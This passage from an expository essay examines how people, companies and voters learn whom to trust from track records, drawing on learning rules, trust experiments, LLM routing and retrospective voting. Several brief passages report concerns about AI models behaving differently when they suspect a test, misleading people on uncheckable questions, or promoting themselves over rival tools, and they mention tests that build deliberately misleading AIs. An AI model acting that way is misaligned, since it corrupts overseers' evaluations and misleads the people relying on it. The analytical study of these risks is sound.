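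For example, suppose forecaster A has been right on 90 of the last 100 days and forecaster B on 60, and the roofer's estimates of their accuracy match these records. Then A is wrong and B is right several days in a row.

| Days in a row | Rescorla-Wagner, α = 0.3 (A, B) | Rescorla-Wagner, α = 0.1 (A, B) | Hedge, η = 0.1 (weight on A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.60 | 95.3% |
| 1 | 0.63, 0.72 | 0.81, 0.64 | 94.8% |
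| 2 | 0.44, 0.80 | 0.73, 0.68 | 94.3% |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.86 | 0.66, 0.71 | 93.7% |

The roofer prefers B after a single bad day with α = 0.3, or after three with α = 0.1. Under Hedge, A and B would have equal weights only after 30 such days.

If the forecasters' competence never changes, discounting old feedback makes estimates of it less precise, and a longer record doesn't fix this. A Rescorla-Wagner estimate is only as precise as an average over the last (2 − α)/α rounds, which is 19 rounds for α = 0.1 and fewer than six for α = 0.3. For a forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time, the estimate will typically be off by 7 percentage points with α = 0.1 and 13 with α = 0.3, even after 1,000 days. A plain average over the same period would typically be off by one percentage point.

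Forgetting makes sense if competence can change. Suppose the roofer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that something has gone wrong with A, such as a broken sensor, and that A is now right only half the time. Each error is five times as likely if this has happened. After two errors in a row, the chance of this is 57 percent, and A will be right the next day with a probability of 67 percent. After three errors, that probability falls to 55 percent, which is below B's 60 percent. She should therefore switch after the third error, as the learner with α = 0.1 does. The learner with α = 0.3 switches too soon, and Hedge switches much too late. Fixed Share, the version of Hedge for changing experts, was designed for this problem.

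### The same record under three labels

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, kept the record the same and changed only its supposed source. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group thought the sequences were an AI model's stock market predictions, another a person's predictions, and the third rolls of dice.

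The researchers compared each sequence with its mirror image, in which every success becomes a failure and the reverse. The share of people who counted on another success was higher after a mostly successful sequence than after its mirror image, by 61 percentage points for human records, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the human and the AI, but a regression did. If there is a difference, people learned slightly less from the AI's record than from the human's, whether it was good or bad. If people were averse to algorithms, we would expect the AI's failures to count for more than the human's.

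The experiment also tests whether people forget old evidence. One pair of sequences had two successes in eight, which came sixth and eighth in one sequence and first and third in the other. Starting from v = 0.5 with α = 0.3, a Rescorla-Wagner learner ends with an estimate of 48 percent for the first and 10 percent for the second. Hedge would treat the two sequences the same, and people judging AI or human records treated them nearly the same. Across all such pairs, the order of the outcomes made almost no difference on average. (For dice, people were less likely to count on a success after recent successes, which is the gambler's fallacy.) One likely reason is that all eight outcomes were on the screen at once, so participants didn't have to remember them. The roofer might also avoid forgetting old evidence if she rereads the old pages of her notebook.

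After the 24 sequences, participants learned how many of their guesses had been right. By design, some did well and others badly. They then chose whether an AI or a human would supply the last sequence. Among those who had judged AI records, 65 percent chose the AI after good results and 47 percent after bad ones. Among those who had judged human records, 25 percent chose the human after good results and 12 percent after bad ones. Bad results thus lowered the share choosing the AI by 18 points and the share choosing the human by 13, and these drops did not differ significantly.

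### Correcting an AI's stated confidence

Many AI systems state how confident they are, and the figure is often too high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and were told immediately whether it was. The puzzles had no solution, so participants could learn only from the confidence figures. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed. In the reversed group, high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong.

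| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern could have reached 97 percent. In the reversed group, 44 percent of participants still did little better than chance in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups. They had started out believing that a confident AI is more likely to be right, and they hardly changed that belief.

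Li and Steyvers explain the results with an extended Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learner turns the AI's stated confidence c into her own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c

Here b is her general trust in the AI and w is how much attention she pays to its confidence. After each round, she changes b by a fraction of her surprise, and w by a fraction of her surprise times the log-odds of c. The fractions can differ for right and wrong answers.

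The average participant started with b = 0.6 and w = 0.69, so when the AI said it was 90 percent sure, she believed it had an 89 percent chance of being right. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, using the average learning rates for the overconfident AI (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w). The next time the AI says it is 90 percent sure, she believes it has an 82 percent chance of being right.

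People learned at different rates from right and wrong answers, and in this experiment that helped them. With the overconfident AI, general trust changed more after wrong answers than after right ones (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed more after right answers (0.51, against 0.14 after wrong ones). Both groups therefore learned most from the outcomes that revealed the AI's bias. But the feedback was immediate, the experiment took about nine minutes, and participants could not check the answers themselves.

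### Errors that count double

Unequal learning rates can also do lasting damage. Suppose a learner uses the rate α₊ after an advisor is right and α₋ after the advisor is wrong. For an advisor with competence p, her estimate settles, on average, where the upward and downward changes cancel:

v = p α₊ / (p α₊ + (1 − p) α₋)

If the two rates are equal, this is p. If errors count double, an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time appears to be right 67 percent of the time. A human who is right 75 percent of the time, and whose errors count normally, then looks better, and this algorithm aversion would persist even after more rounds.

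There is little evidence that people learn from algorithms in this way. Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues tracked the mouse movements of 50 people over 900 decisions (*I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, 2026). People hesitated longer and moved the mouse less directly when they relied on human advice than when they relied on an algorithm's. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people revised their beliefs about human advice more thoroughly, and suggest that this could cause algorithm aversion. But mouse movements are an indirect measure of belief, and the sample was small.

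Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In their experiment, 148 people played 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled human and some AI. In each round they decided whether to invest with the partner, who could give something back. A program made each partner do so 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. People trusted both kinds of partner equally at first, but over time they invested more with the AI. They learned from successes at the same rate for both but reacted less to the AI's failures. Underreacting to failures is also a mistake, because if failures count half as much as successes, a partner who is reliable 80 percent of the time looks 89 percent reliable.

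The difference between the two kinds of task may explain part of the contradiction. Keeping someone's money is a betrayal, while misjudging a student is only an error, and people may judge betrayal more harshly in a human than in a machine. None of these studies tested that directly.

### When a machine's error means more

Even a learner who follows probability theory exactly can have good reason to react more strongly to a machine's error than to a human's. Suppose the roofer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new AI forecaster works and is right 95 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance that it has a serious flaw and is right only 55 percent of the time. She expects it to be right 87 percent of the time. She thinks her human forecaster is equally likely to be right 85 or 75 percent of the time, so she expects him to be right 80 percent of the time. If each makes one mistake,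 the accuracy she expects falls to 67 percent for the AI but only to 79 percent for the human, so she should switch to the human.

The difference comes entirely from what she believed beforehand. A mistake reveals more about an advisor whose competence could be very high or very low. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had high expectations of the model. Those who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about six. Participants also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. If so, a human's past error is a weaker guide to future performance than a machine's, since the machine will repeat its error on the same case.

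This can justify losing some confidence in the model, but not choosing the humans over it. The people who saw both records had 10 or 15 direct comparisons, depending on the experiment, and most of them saw the model do better. In the first experiment, those who had seen both estimated, on average, that the model would come within five points of the truth 37 percent of the time and that they would do so 32 percent of the time, but only 23 percent of them chose the model. The reasonable kind of aversion also disappears once the roofer has a long enough record, because the evidence soon outweighs her first guess about whether the AI works, whereas a learner who counts errors double stays averse however long the record is.

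Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later offered another explanation, which is described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* People may accept that human forecasts vary more, and are sometimes very bad, because they want a chance of a nearly perfect one. That can be sensible if only near-perfect forecasts earn a bonus. An advisor who is always off by eight points would never have earned the $1 bonus, while one who is exactly right a quarter of the time and wildly wrong otherwise would have earned it a quarter of the time. But this explanation doesn't fit the original experiments well. The model earned more than the humans under the actual bonus rules, and in the larger airline experiment, participants in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right.

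## Can trust in AI advisors be learned from their track records?

Software companies have close to ideal conditions for learning which AI model to trust. Several models can write the same piece of code, and a test shows within seconds whether each version works. A large company may send out thousands of such requests a day, so it can learn in a morning what would take the roofer more than a year.

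Most answers from AI advisors are hard to score. No test can detect whether a summary leaves out the main point, and a company's customers seldom report whether an answer helped them. Producing another answer costs very little, but judging one takes a person's time or a second, more expensive model. The number of checks therefore limits how fast the company learns which advisors to trust.

### Choosing among models with few checks

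Suppose T questions arrive and the company can check only about m of them. For each question it draws at random, with probability m/T, whether to check every model's answer, and it updates the Hedge weights only after a check. The draw takes no account of the question, so on average the regret on the checked questions is a fraction m/T of the whole. Hedge's bound for m rounds is √((m/2) ln N), and multiplying by T/m gives

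Regret ≤ T × √(ln N / (2m))

The average regret per question depends only on the number of checks. With ten models, 461 checks are enough to come within five percentage points of the best one, whether the company answers a thousand questions or a million.

This rule looks for the single best model, but different models may be best at different questions. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, try to send each question to the model that will answer it best. Their method has three steps:

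1. Software turns each question into a list of d numbers that describe it. Each of the K models has an unknown list of d numbers of its own. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the model's expected score on that question.
2. The learner sends the question to the model with the highest estimated score.
3. After every T/m questions, she checks the answers to one past question and updates her estimates. She picks the question that adds most to what she knows, which tends to be one unlike those she has already checked.

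If she can check all the models' answers to a question, her regret is of order dT/√m, ignoring logarithms. This regret compares her with somebody who sends every question to the right model, which is a harder standard than the best single model. Wei and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no rule can achieve regret below the order of √d × T/√m, so their method is at most a factor of about √d from the best possible. With bandit feedback, where she can check only the answer of the model she chose, her regret bound grows by a factor of √K.

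They simulated 60,000 questions to six models, with d = 40.

| Questions checked | Regret, checking all six answers | Regret, checking only the chosen model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

For the same effort, comparing all six models on a few questions works much better than judging one answer on each of many questions. Judging all six answers to 1,000 questions, or 6,000 answers in total, led to a regret of 673, while judging one answer to each of 10,000 questions led to 1,839. Looking back for an informative question to check, instead of checking the current one, reduced regret by a quarter when the learner saw one answer per check and had 20,000 checks. When the learner saw all six answers, looking back made little difference, and with 1,000 or 2,000 checks it did slightly worse.

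These scores depend on the judge. GPT-4 scored the answers in this dataset, and two of the six models were versions of GPT-4, which together won 52 percent of the comparisons. Their answers may have been better, but if a judge gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, the learner will give more weight to models that produce such answers.

Choosing what to check matters even more when checks are extremely scarce. Vineyard managers can typically measure how much frost their vines will withstand only two to five times a season. Goebel, Solow and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors*, run Hedge over existing prediction models and measure on days when the models with the most weight disagree. Their method uses weather records from past years to decide whether to measure now or wait for a bigger disagreement. This worked better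 than choosing the days uniformly. Checking a question on which all the experts agree can't change their relative weights. A company should still check some random answers, because models that share a mistake won't disagree about it.

### Language models as learners of trust

AI systems increasingly consult other AI systems, so they too have to decide whom to trust. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are well suited to computing Hedge's weights. Their attention operation gives each item the weight exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all items. If each expert's score is −η times its total loss, these weights are exactly Hedge's.

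Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, use this to design a two-layer transformer that runs weighted majority. They also trained a small transformer on sequences of advice from four experts without giving it a rule. After 1,000 rounds its regret was −21, compared with 5 for multiplicative weights, the family of rules that includes Hedge. Its regret was negative because it learned to combine the experts and to reverse the advice of those who were usually wrong, much like the log-odds vote.

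Large language models that had no such training did worse. Anand and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B the same kind of task for 100 rounds. In one version, the model saw the whole history, and in another it could also write itself a short note after each round. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's average regret, first when the task was presented as a story about weather forecasters and then when it was described abstractly.

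| The four experts | Without a note | With a note |
|---|---|---|
| One is right at least 90% of the time | 12.7, 13.9 | 7.7, 7.6 |
| The best is right 60–70% of the time, the others 40–60% | 8.5, 8.2 | 8.7, 6.0 |
| One is right at most 10% of the time | 21.9, 17.5 | 12.5, 5.0 |

With four experts and 100 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most 8.3 on any sequence. Without a note, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as someone who follows whoever was right in the last round. When it kept a note, it often recorded a running tally for each expert, such as 94 right out of 100, which is all the information Hedge uses. Qwen-3-14B wrote down only who had just been right. In the first weather task, its regret was 32 when that note was its only memory, versus 13 with the full history and no note.

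Anand and colleagues report that both models performed worse than multiplicative weights. But they turned off the models' reasoning modes and did not let them use tools, and both models are well over a year old. A current model that can run code could run Hedge directly.

A model may also start out biased towards one kind of source. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2024. On a trust scale from 1 to 100, all eight rated human experts above algorithms, by 5 to 31 points on average. The models then saw ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes. One of the two had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. When the models had to bet $100 on one of them, they favoured the algorithm.

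In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. The table gives the chance of betting on the better predictor, calculated from their regressions for a typical task.

| | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

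The newer models mostly follow the track record. The remaining preference for algorithms in their bets just misses statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their stated trust, however, has shifted toward the algorithm since 2024, and they now rate it above the human more often than not.

### Nine copies and one human

Suppose a company consults one human specialist and nine copies of the same AI model sold under different brand names. With equal starting weights, the human has 10 percent of the weight and the copies together have 90. The copies always have the same losses, so the human's total loss must be (ln 9)/η lower than the model's to match their combined weight, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and each mistake has a loss of 1, the human must make about 22 fewer mistakes than the model. That takes about 220 questions if the human is right 90 percent of the time and the model 80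 percent.

As with the 1,000 new apps, the copies should share one starting weight. The human then starts at 50 percent and each of the nine copies at 5.6 percent, and adding a tenth copy doesn't change the human's share. Vendors may not tell the company which products are copies, but it can find out by comparing their errors. If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions and err independently, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions in 1,000. Near-copies with the same error rate will both be wrong on almost 100.

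Models can behave alike without sharing code. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, trained five kinds of classifier, none of them a language model, to detect network attacks and credit card fraud. Each used a different random 60 percent of the input features, yet their predictions had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Accurate models agree partly because they are right, so these figures overstate how much the classifiers' errors overlap. Even so, five such products don't amount to five independent opinions.

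Wang's own rule updates a model's weight according to its marginal contribution, which is the group's loss without the model minus its loss with it. Suppose nine copies of a model give an event a 20 percent chance, the human gives it 90 percent, and it happens. With equal weights and squared error, the human's contribution is +0.107 and each copy's is −0.011. The rule therefore favors the human, but it penalizes each copy only slightly, because dropping any one copy would hardly have changed the group's forecast. At the same learning rate, the human gains on the copies in this round about a fifth as fast as under Hedge. Having the copies share one starting weight seems simpler and better.

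### A record that belongs to a predecessor

The change between Bo and colleagues' two experiments took about 18 months. Anyone who learned in 2024 that a company's small models were bad at judging a human's record would have been wrong to assume the same of their successors, and the next change could be for the worse. Because the brand name stays the same, anyone who tracks advisors by name will credit the new version with the old one's successes.

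The company can enter each version as a newcomer, using the method for sleeping experts. It can also put last year's questions to the new version, which would be impossible with a meteorologist. If the new version gets 80 of 100 stored questions right, the company can be about 95 percent confident that its accuracy on such questions is within eight points of 80 percent. That is enough to notice a big drop from 90 percent. But the old questions and their answers may have entered the new version's training data, which would make it look better than it is.

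A model's track record in testing may also be a poor guide to its behavior in real use if it acts differently when it suspects a test. Wei and colleagues' procedure gives some protection, because the learner chooses which answers to check after the models have given them, so the models can't tell from the question whether their answers will be checked.

### Advisors that learn from their users

Unlike the weather forecast a roofer uses, a language model's advice may come partly from its users' own opinions, because developers train models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens if users then treat the model's opinion as independent evidence.

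In their model, one AI advises a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. In every round, each user makes a noisy observation of it. The AI learns the users' beliefs and gives each user's confidence a weight of λ₁. The users hear the AI's combined belief and give its confidence a weight of λ₂. Each user's confidence therefore comes back to the group multiplied by

(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂

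With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81. The echo shrinks on each round trip, though the same evidence ends up counting about five times. The group becomes overconfident but still finds the truth in the long run. If both weights are 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and after 20 round trips the echo is 45 times as strong as the original. Real observations add only a fixed amount of confidence per round, so the echo soon outweighs them. The group becomes certain of whatever its early errors suggested, and Qiu and colleagues prove that it never converges on the truth.

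Qiu and colleagues concede that people may trust each voice less as the group grows, so a weight of 0.11 may be harder to reach than it sounds. Independent fact-checking can also weaken the loop. Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all played by a language model, discussed questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. The agents consulted an authority whose only information was the agents' own beliefs. On all four questions tested, the group ended near one extreme.

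The evidence from real users is weaker. In about 167,000 people's conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to turn downwards when a new model version arrived. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

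People often score advice by whether it agrees with what they already think. An advisor that has learned their beliefs then has an almost perfect track record, and Hedge will give it nearly all the weight. Scoring advice against outcomes that nobody involved controls, such as rain or a failed software test, prevents this.

### From questions with answers to questions without

Researchers have tested most of these methods on questions with answer keys. Liu and Etesami, for instance, tested theirs on school mathematics, common-sense puzzles and yes-or-no questions. Feedback on code and mathematics comes quickly because tests can check a program and a proof checker can check a proof. Feedback on strategy comes years later, if at all, and there is hardly any on ethics.

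Some people nevertheless want AI advice to earn trust through its record. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google start from the fact that everybody depends on others' expertise because nobody can master every subject. They argue that trust in AI as a source of knowledge should rest on properties people can verify, including demonstrable competence and openness to being proved wrong.

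Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that AI systems should start forecasting important questions now, so that people have a long record to judge them by when the stakes are higher. It expects AI forecasters to be accepted more readily than human ones were, because people are already used to scoring AI with numbers. One AI could write questions about tomorrow's news, a second could answer them and a third could score the answers the next day, which would produce far more rounds of feedback than any human forecaster has had.

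The same article grants that there will be no outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead. It proposes that researchers find out which kinds of argument lead people to accurate forecasts over one to twelve months, then rely on the same kinds for longer forecasts. People would have to understand the lessons, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly". If researchers learn only that some enormous, unreadable prompt gives good results, they have no reason to expect it to work over 30 years.

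The article also describes the opposite test, in which a team makes an AI as subtly misleading as it can and checks whether the people it advises notice. If they don't, people should assume that a dishonest AI could also mislead them about the distant future. Another idea is to train a model only on data from before some past year and then ask it about the decades since. This is difficult because web pages change after publication and can reveal what happened later.

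Forethought also doubts that track records transfer to questions that are harder to score. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, it expects good records in forecasting but questions how anyone would score a conceptual clarification, which may be satisfying without clarifying anything. Training that rewards what people find helpful could produce advisors that are persuasive instead of truthful. An AI that seeks power would have a reason to mislead people on questions where they can't check its answers. A mediocre tool could also win trust early and keep it by recommending itself and criticizing competing tools. People who consult only that tool would not see that another has become better.

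As with the town's forecasts for next year, a longer record doesn't show whether skill carries over. Suppose an AI model has been right on 90 percent of checkable questions, and a minister wants its advice on long-term strategy. She thinks it equally likely that its skill carries over, making it right 90 percent of the time on strategy too, or that it doesn't, making it right 55 percent of the time. She should expect it to be right on strategy 72.5 percent of the time. Another 10,000 correct answers on checkable questions won't change this, because both possibilities imply the same record on those questions.

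She would learn much more by testing the model on twenty old strategy questions whose outcomes are now known, provided it didn't learn those outcomes in training. If it gets 16 of them right, the probability that its skill carries over rises from 50 to 87 percent, and she should expect it to be right 85 percent of the time.

Most ethical questions have no later event that settles them in this way. The 2024 Forethought article suggests checks that are still possible, such as whether an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, and whether people answer factual questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related questions with it. An advisor that fails such checks deserves less trust, but an advisor could pass them and still be consistently wrong about what is right.

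## Do elections work as a way of learning whom to entrust with power?

Voters who trust a party give it the power to govern for several years, rather than just following its advice, and at the next election they decide whether it may continue. Retrospective voting means voting for or against those in office based on how things went while they governed.

The political scientist V. O. Key argued in the 1960s that American voters respond to how well they have been governed, and Morris Fiorina turned the idea into a theory in 1981. In Fiorina's view, people needn't know what a government's policies were, because they live with the results. He wrote, "If jobs have been lost, something is wrong" (quoted in Larsen 2017, *Power Reveals*). Larsen adds that the theory assumes results reflect the quality of the government. Many studies have found the basic pattern, that governments win more votes when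 the economy does well.

### Choosing the able, punishing the idle

Voters may treat the past term as evidence of who will govern well in the next one, which political scientists call selection, or they may punish a bad term so that future governments try harder, which is called sanctioning.

In John Ferejohn's 1986 model, elections work purely by sanctioning. All politicians are equally able, so voters can learn nothing about whom to prefer. They re-elect the incumbent if results reach a set standard, and the prospect of losing office makes the incumbent work. Suppose a government gets good results 70 percent of the time if it works hard and 40 percent if it doesn't. If voters re-elect it only after good results, hard work raises its chance of another term by 30 points. If luck matters more and the chances of good results are 55 and 45 percent, hard work adds only 10 points, and the government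 may not make the effort.

Choosing the party that will govern best can conflict with sanctioning a government that has done badly. Suppose a government has been lazy, but voters still think it has a 60 percent chance of governing well next term, against 50 percent for the opposition. Voters who care only about the next term will re-elect it. A government that foresees this has no electoral reason to work hard, so sanctioning works only if voters will sometimes vote out a party they expect to do better.

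In a laboratory experiment published in 2012, Jonathan Woon tested whether people vote to select good politicians or to reward and punish past results. To maximize their future payoffs, participants should have concentrated on selection, but they strongly tended to reward and punish. Further experiments suggested that they did so partly because it was hard to work out what the results implied about the politician, and partly because they valued holding politicians to account. This is a mistaken way to choose politicians, but it may still serve voters well, because politicians who expect it have a reason to work.

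Hedge deals only with selection. Its regret bound treats each expert's losses as given, so it doesn't count any reduction in those losses caused by fear of dismissal. Policy regret would count this reduction.

### Twenty elections

An election can be treated as a learning problem in which the parties are the experts, each term is a round, and the loss measures how badly the term went. Voters get only bandit feedback, meaning they see the loss only for the party that governed.

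Suppose there are two parties and 20 elections, which is 80 years of four-year terms. Even if voters could see how the opposition would have governed, Hedge's regret bound would be 2.6 terms. If they see only how the winner governed (bandit feedback), the bound for EXP3 is 7.5 terms. A country that tossed a coin at every election would have an expected regret of at most 10 terms. To guarantee an average regret of at most 5 percent of a term per election, EXP3 needs about 1,100 elections, or more than 4,400 years.

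These are worst cases, and voters may find the better party much sooner if it is better by a wide and steady margin. But voters also use a cruder rule than EXP3. Suppose they keep a government after a good term and dismiss it after a bad one. Party A governs well in 70 percent of its terms and party B in 50 percent. A then stays in office for an average of 3.3 terms at a time and B for two, so A governs 62.5 percent of the time. The share of good terms is, by coincidence, also 62.5 percent. It would be 60 percent if voters tossed a coin and 70 percent if they always elected A. More elections don't raise it, because the rule uses only the last term.

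Sanctioning could make up for this. If fear of dismissal raises each party's share of good terms by ten points, to 80 percent for A and 60 percent for the other, the crude rule produces good terms 73 percent of the time. Always electing A without that fear would produce them 70 percent of the time.

EXP3 also occasionally follows an advisor with a low weight. Electorates don't do this on purpose, but governments tend to lose votes the longer they rule, which gives the opposition a turn in power even when the government's record doesn't justify a change.

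### Where the comparison breaks down

Elections differ from the learning problem in ways that mostly make learning harder. Parties change their leaders and programmes, so after 20 elections nobody from the first government remains. If voters treat each new leader as a newcomer, each leader's record is very short. Voters also disagree about what counts as a loss. One voter may see a tax cut as a success and another as a failure, so no single number from 0 to 1 describes a government's term for both.

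A government's results depend partly on luck. Larsen notes that Machiavelli thought a prince's ability mattered about as much as fortune, or slightly less, and adds that the balance varies by country. A British prime minister with a majority can usually pass the laws they want, while an American president needs the agreement of two chambers whose members may want the president to fail. In an economy open to trade, even a skilled government can do little about a global recession.

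Suppose party A's terms turn out well 60 percent of the time and party B's 50 percent, and each has governed for ten terms. The probability that A has the better record is only 59 percent. B has the better record with a probability of 25 percent, and otherwise they tie. Having many voters doesn't solve this. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently, but voters who live through the same recession can be misled in the same way.

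The effects of many policies also appear only after the next election. A school reform may raise wages 15 years later, when the children have jobs. In the theory of delayed feedback, a late outcome still counts toward the record of the expert who caused it. But voters tend to credit or blame whoever is in office when the outcome arrives, which may well be the party that opposed the reform.

### Judging a term by its last year

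According to numerous earlier studies, economic growth in the election year influences American presidential elections far more than total growth over the four-year term. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, looked for the reason in a series of surveys and experiments that had more than two dozen parts and ran from March 2010 to July 2012 (Maclay, 2014, *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns*).

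They first asked people how they judged a president's economic record. Most intended to weigh all four years about equally, with slightly more weight on recent ones. Then they showed participants graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and asked for a verdict. These verdicts depended mostly on the last year. When participants also saw total growth over the term, the emphasis on the election year disappeared.

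Healy and Lenz conclude that voters want to know total growth over a president's term, seldom get it from the news, and use recent growth instead without noticing. The usual explanations had been that voters forget the early years or think the last year more informative. Suppose annual growth is 4, 4, 3 and 0 percent under one president and −2, 1, 2 and 4 percent under another. Total growth is 11.4 percent under the first and 5 percent under the second, but the second can campaign on stronger growth in the election year.

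Healy and Lenz's participants saw all four years at once and still relied on the last. The people in Herold and colleagues' experiment also saw a whole record at once, but they did not rely on the end of it. One likely reason for the difference is that counting successes is easier than adding up growth rates.

In 2012, Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz found similar biases in games far simpler than politics. Participants received payments from an "allocator" over a series of periods and then chose whether to keep it or get a new one. Although the researchers told them that all periods counted equally and paid them accordingly, participants gave recent payments too much weight when they knew that the decision was near. Rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance had the same effect. In another experiment, winning or losing an unrelated lottery affected whether participants kept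 the allocator.

The bias towards the last year wastes evidence. Suppose good government adds half a point to growth every year, while luck typically moves a year's growth by two points in either direction. A good government will have above-normal growth in the election year 60 percent of the time, but its average growth over a four-year term will be above normal 69 percent of the time. A voter might reasonably ignore the first year because it owes so much to the previous government, but average growth over the other three years would still be above normal 67 percent of the time.

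Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, says that voters therefore choose presidents largely by chance. He suggests that if the 2008 financial crisis had begun a year later, after the election, John McCain might well have beaten Barack Obama. According to Maclay, other researchers have calculated that voters would have elected a different president in 1952, 1968 and 2000 if they had judged the whole term.

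Governments can also exploit the bias. In 1971 and 1972 President Richard Nixon pressed the head of the US central bank to stimulate the economy before the election, which Nixon then won by a landslide. Many people later blamed this policy for the high inflation that followed. Voters who judge only the last year give governments a reason to save their efforts for it. Healy and Lenz propose an inexpensive remedy in which statistical agencies publish total growth since the start of the term next to the latest figures.

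### Learning over several terms

Over a longer period, voters look more like competent learners. Someone who averages a government's results should react less to each new one as the record grows. Suppose a voter first estimates that a government manages the economy well in half of all years, and holds that estimate as firmly as if she had already seen two good years and two bad ones. A good first year raises her estimate from 50 to 60 percent. If four of the first eight years are good, a good ninth year raises it only from 50 to 54 percent.

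There is also a reason to expect the opposite. A government becomes more responsible for the state of the economy the longer it has been in office, so voters might hold it more strictly to account. Larsen (2019), in *Incumbent Tenure Crowds Out Economic Voting*, tested the two predictions against each other in three ways:

- Across elections in a diverse set of countries, support for governments that had been in office longer depended less on economic growth.
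- In 60 election surveys from ten countries, voters' opinions of the economy had more influence on their support for a government when it was new.
- A municipal reform in Denmark gave some voters new local leaders. These voters responded more strongly to the local economy than others did.

All three results fit a learner who averages, but not a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a constant learning rate, who would react as strongly in the twelfth year as in the first. The Danish result is especially useful because it came from a reform that gave voters new leaders, whereas long-lasting national governments may differ from others in many ways.

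Voters who make up their minds about a government early and then stop listening would also react less and less to the economy, so the results fit this less flattering explanation too. Reacting less is right only if the government's competence stays the same. If an able leader hands over to a poor one in the same party, voters who rely on the old record will notice too late.

### Inflation and the 2024 election

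Prices rose quickly in the United States after 2020, and many commentators blamed inflation for the Democrats' defeat in 2024. In surveys, people who report higher inflation think worse of the government, but this could be because people who already dislike the government are quicker to report that prices have gone up.

Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, ran an experiment in a nationally representative survey a few days before the election. They prompted some participants to think about inflation. The prompt reduced support for the Democrats, the party in office, especially among independents and Democrats. Aytaç and colleagues conclude that inflation probably contributed to the Democrats' defeat.

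In the 2024 presidential election, the Republican candidate made slight gains in counties where prices had risen more, according to an analysis reported in *Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse* (Petrova, 2026). *Inflation Blame Attribution and the 2022 US Congressional Elections* reports that people who felt more personally burdened by inflation were more inclined to support Republicans in those elections.

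This is good evidence that voters punish governments for inflation, but the experiment changed only what participants were thinking about. They learned nothing new about prices or the government, so a learner who had already taken inflation into account should not have changed her mind. The prompt changed opinions because people judge by whatever comes to mind, much as Healy and Lenz's participants judged by the last year.

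The evidence also does not settle whether the government deserved the blame. Prices rose in many countries at once, and governments elsewhere lost votes too. A careful voter would compare her country with similar ones and judge the government by the difference. If prices rose by 8 percent both at home and in neighbouring countries, she has learned little about her own government.

In eleven experiments reported in *Quality Control*, Hart and Matthews (2023) had participants follow a government's results over time and form a judgement in their own way. Participants showed a clear bias towards recent results, but they regularly compared the results with a benchmark and made reasonable use of the information they had. Outside the laboratory, voters would first have to find a benchmark, such as foreign prices, which the news reports far less often than domestic ones.

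### Sharks, storms and blame

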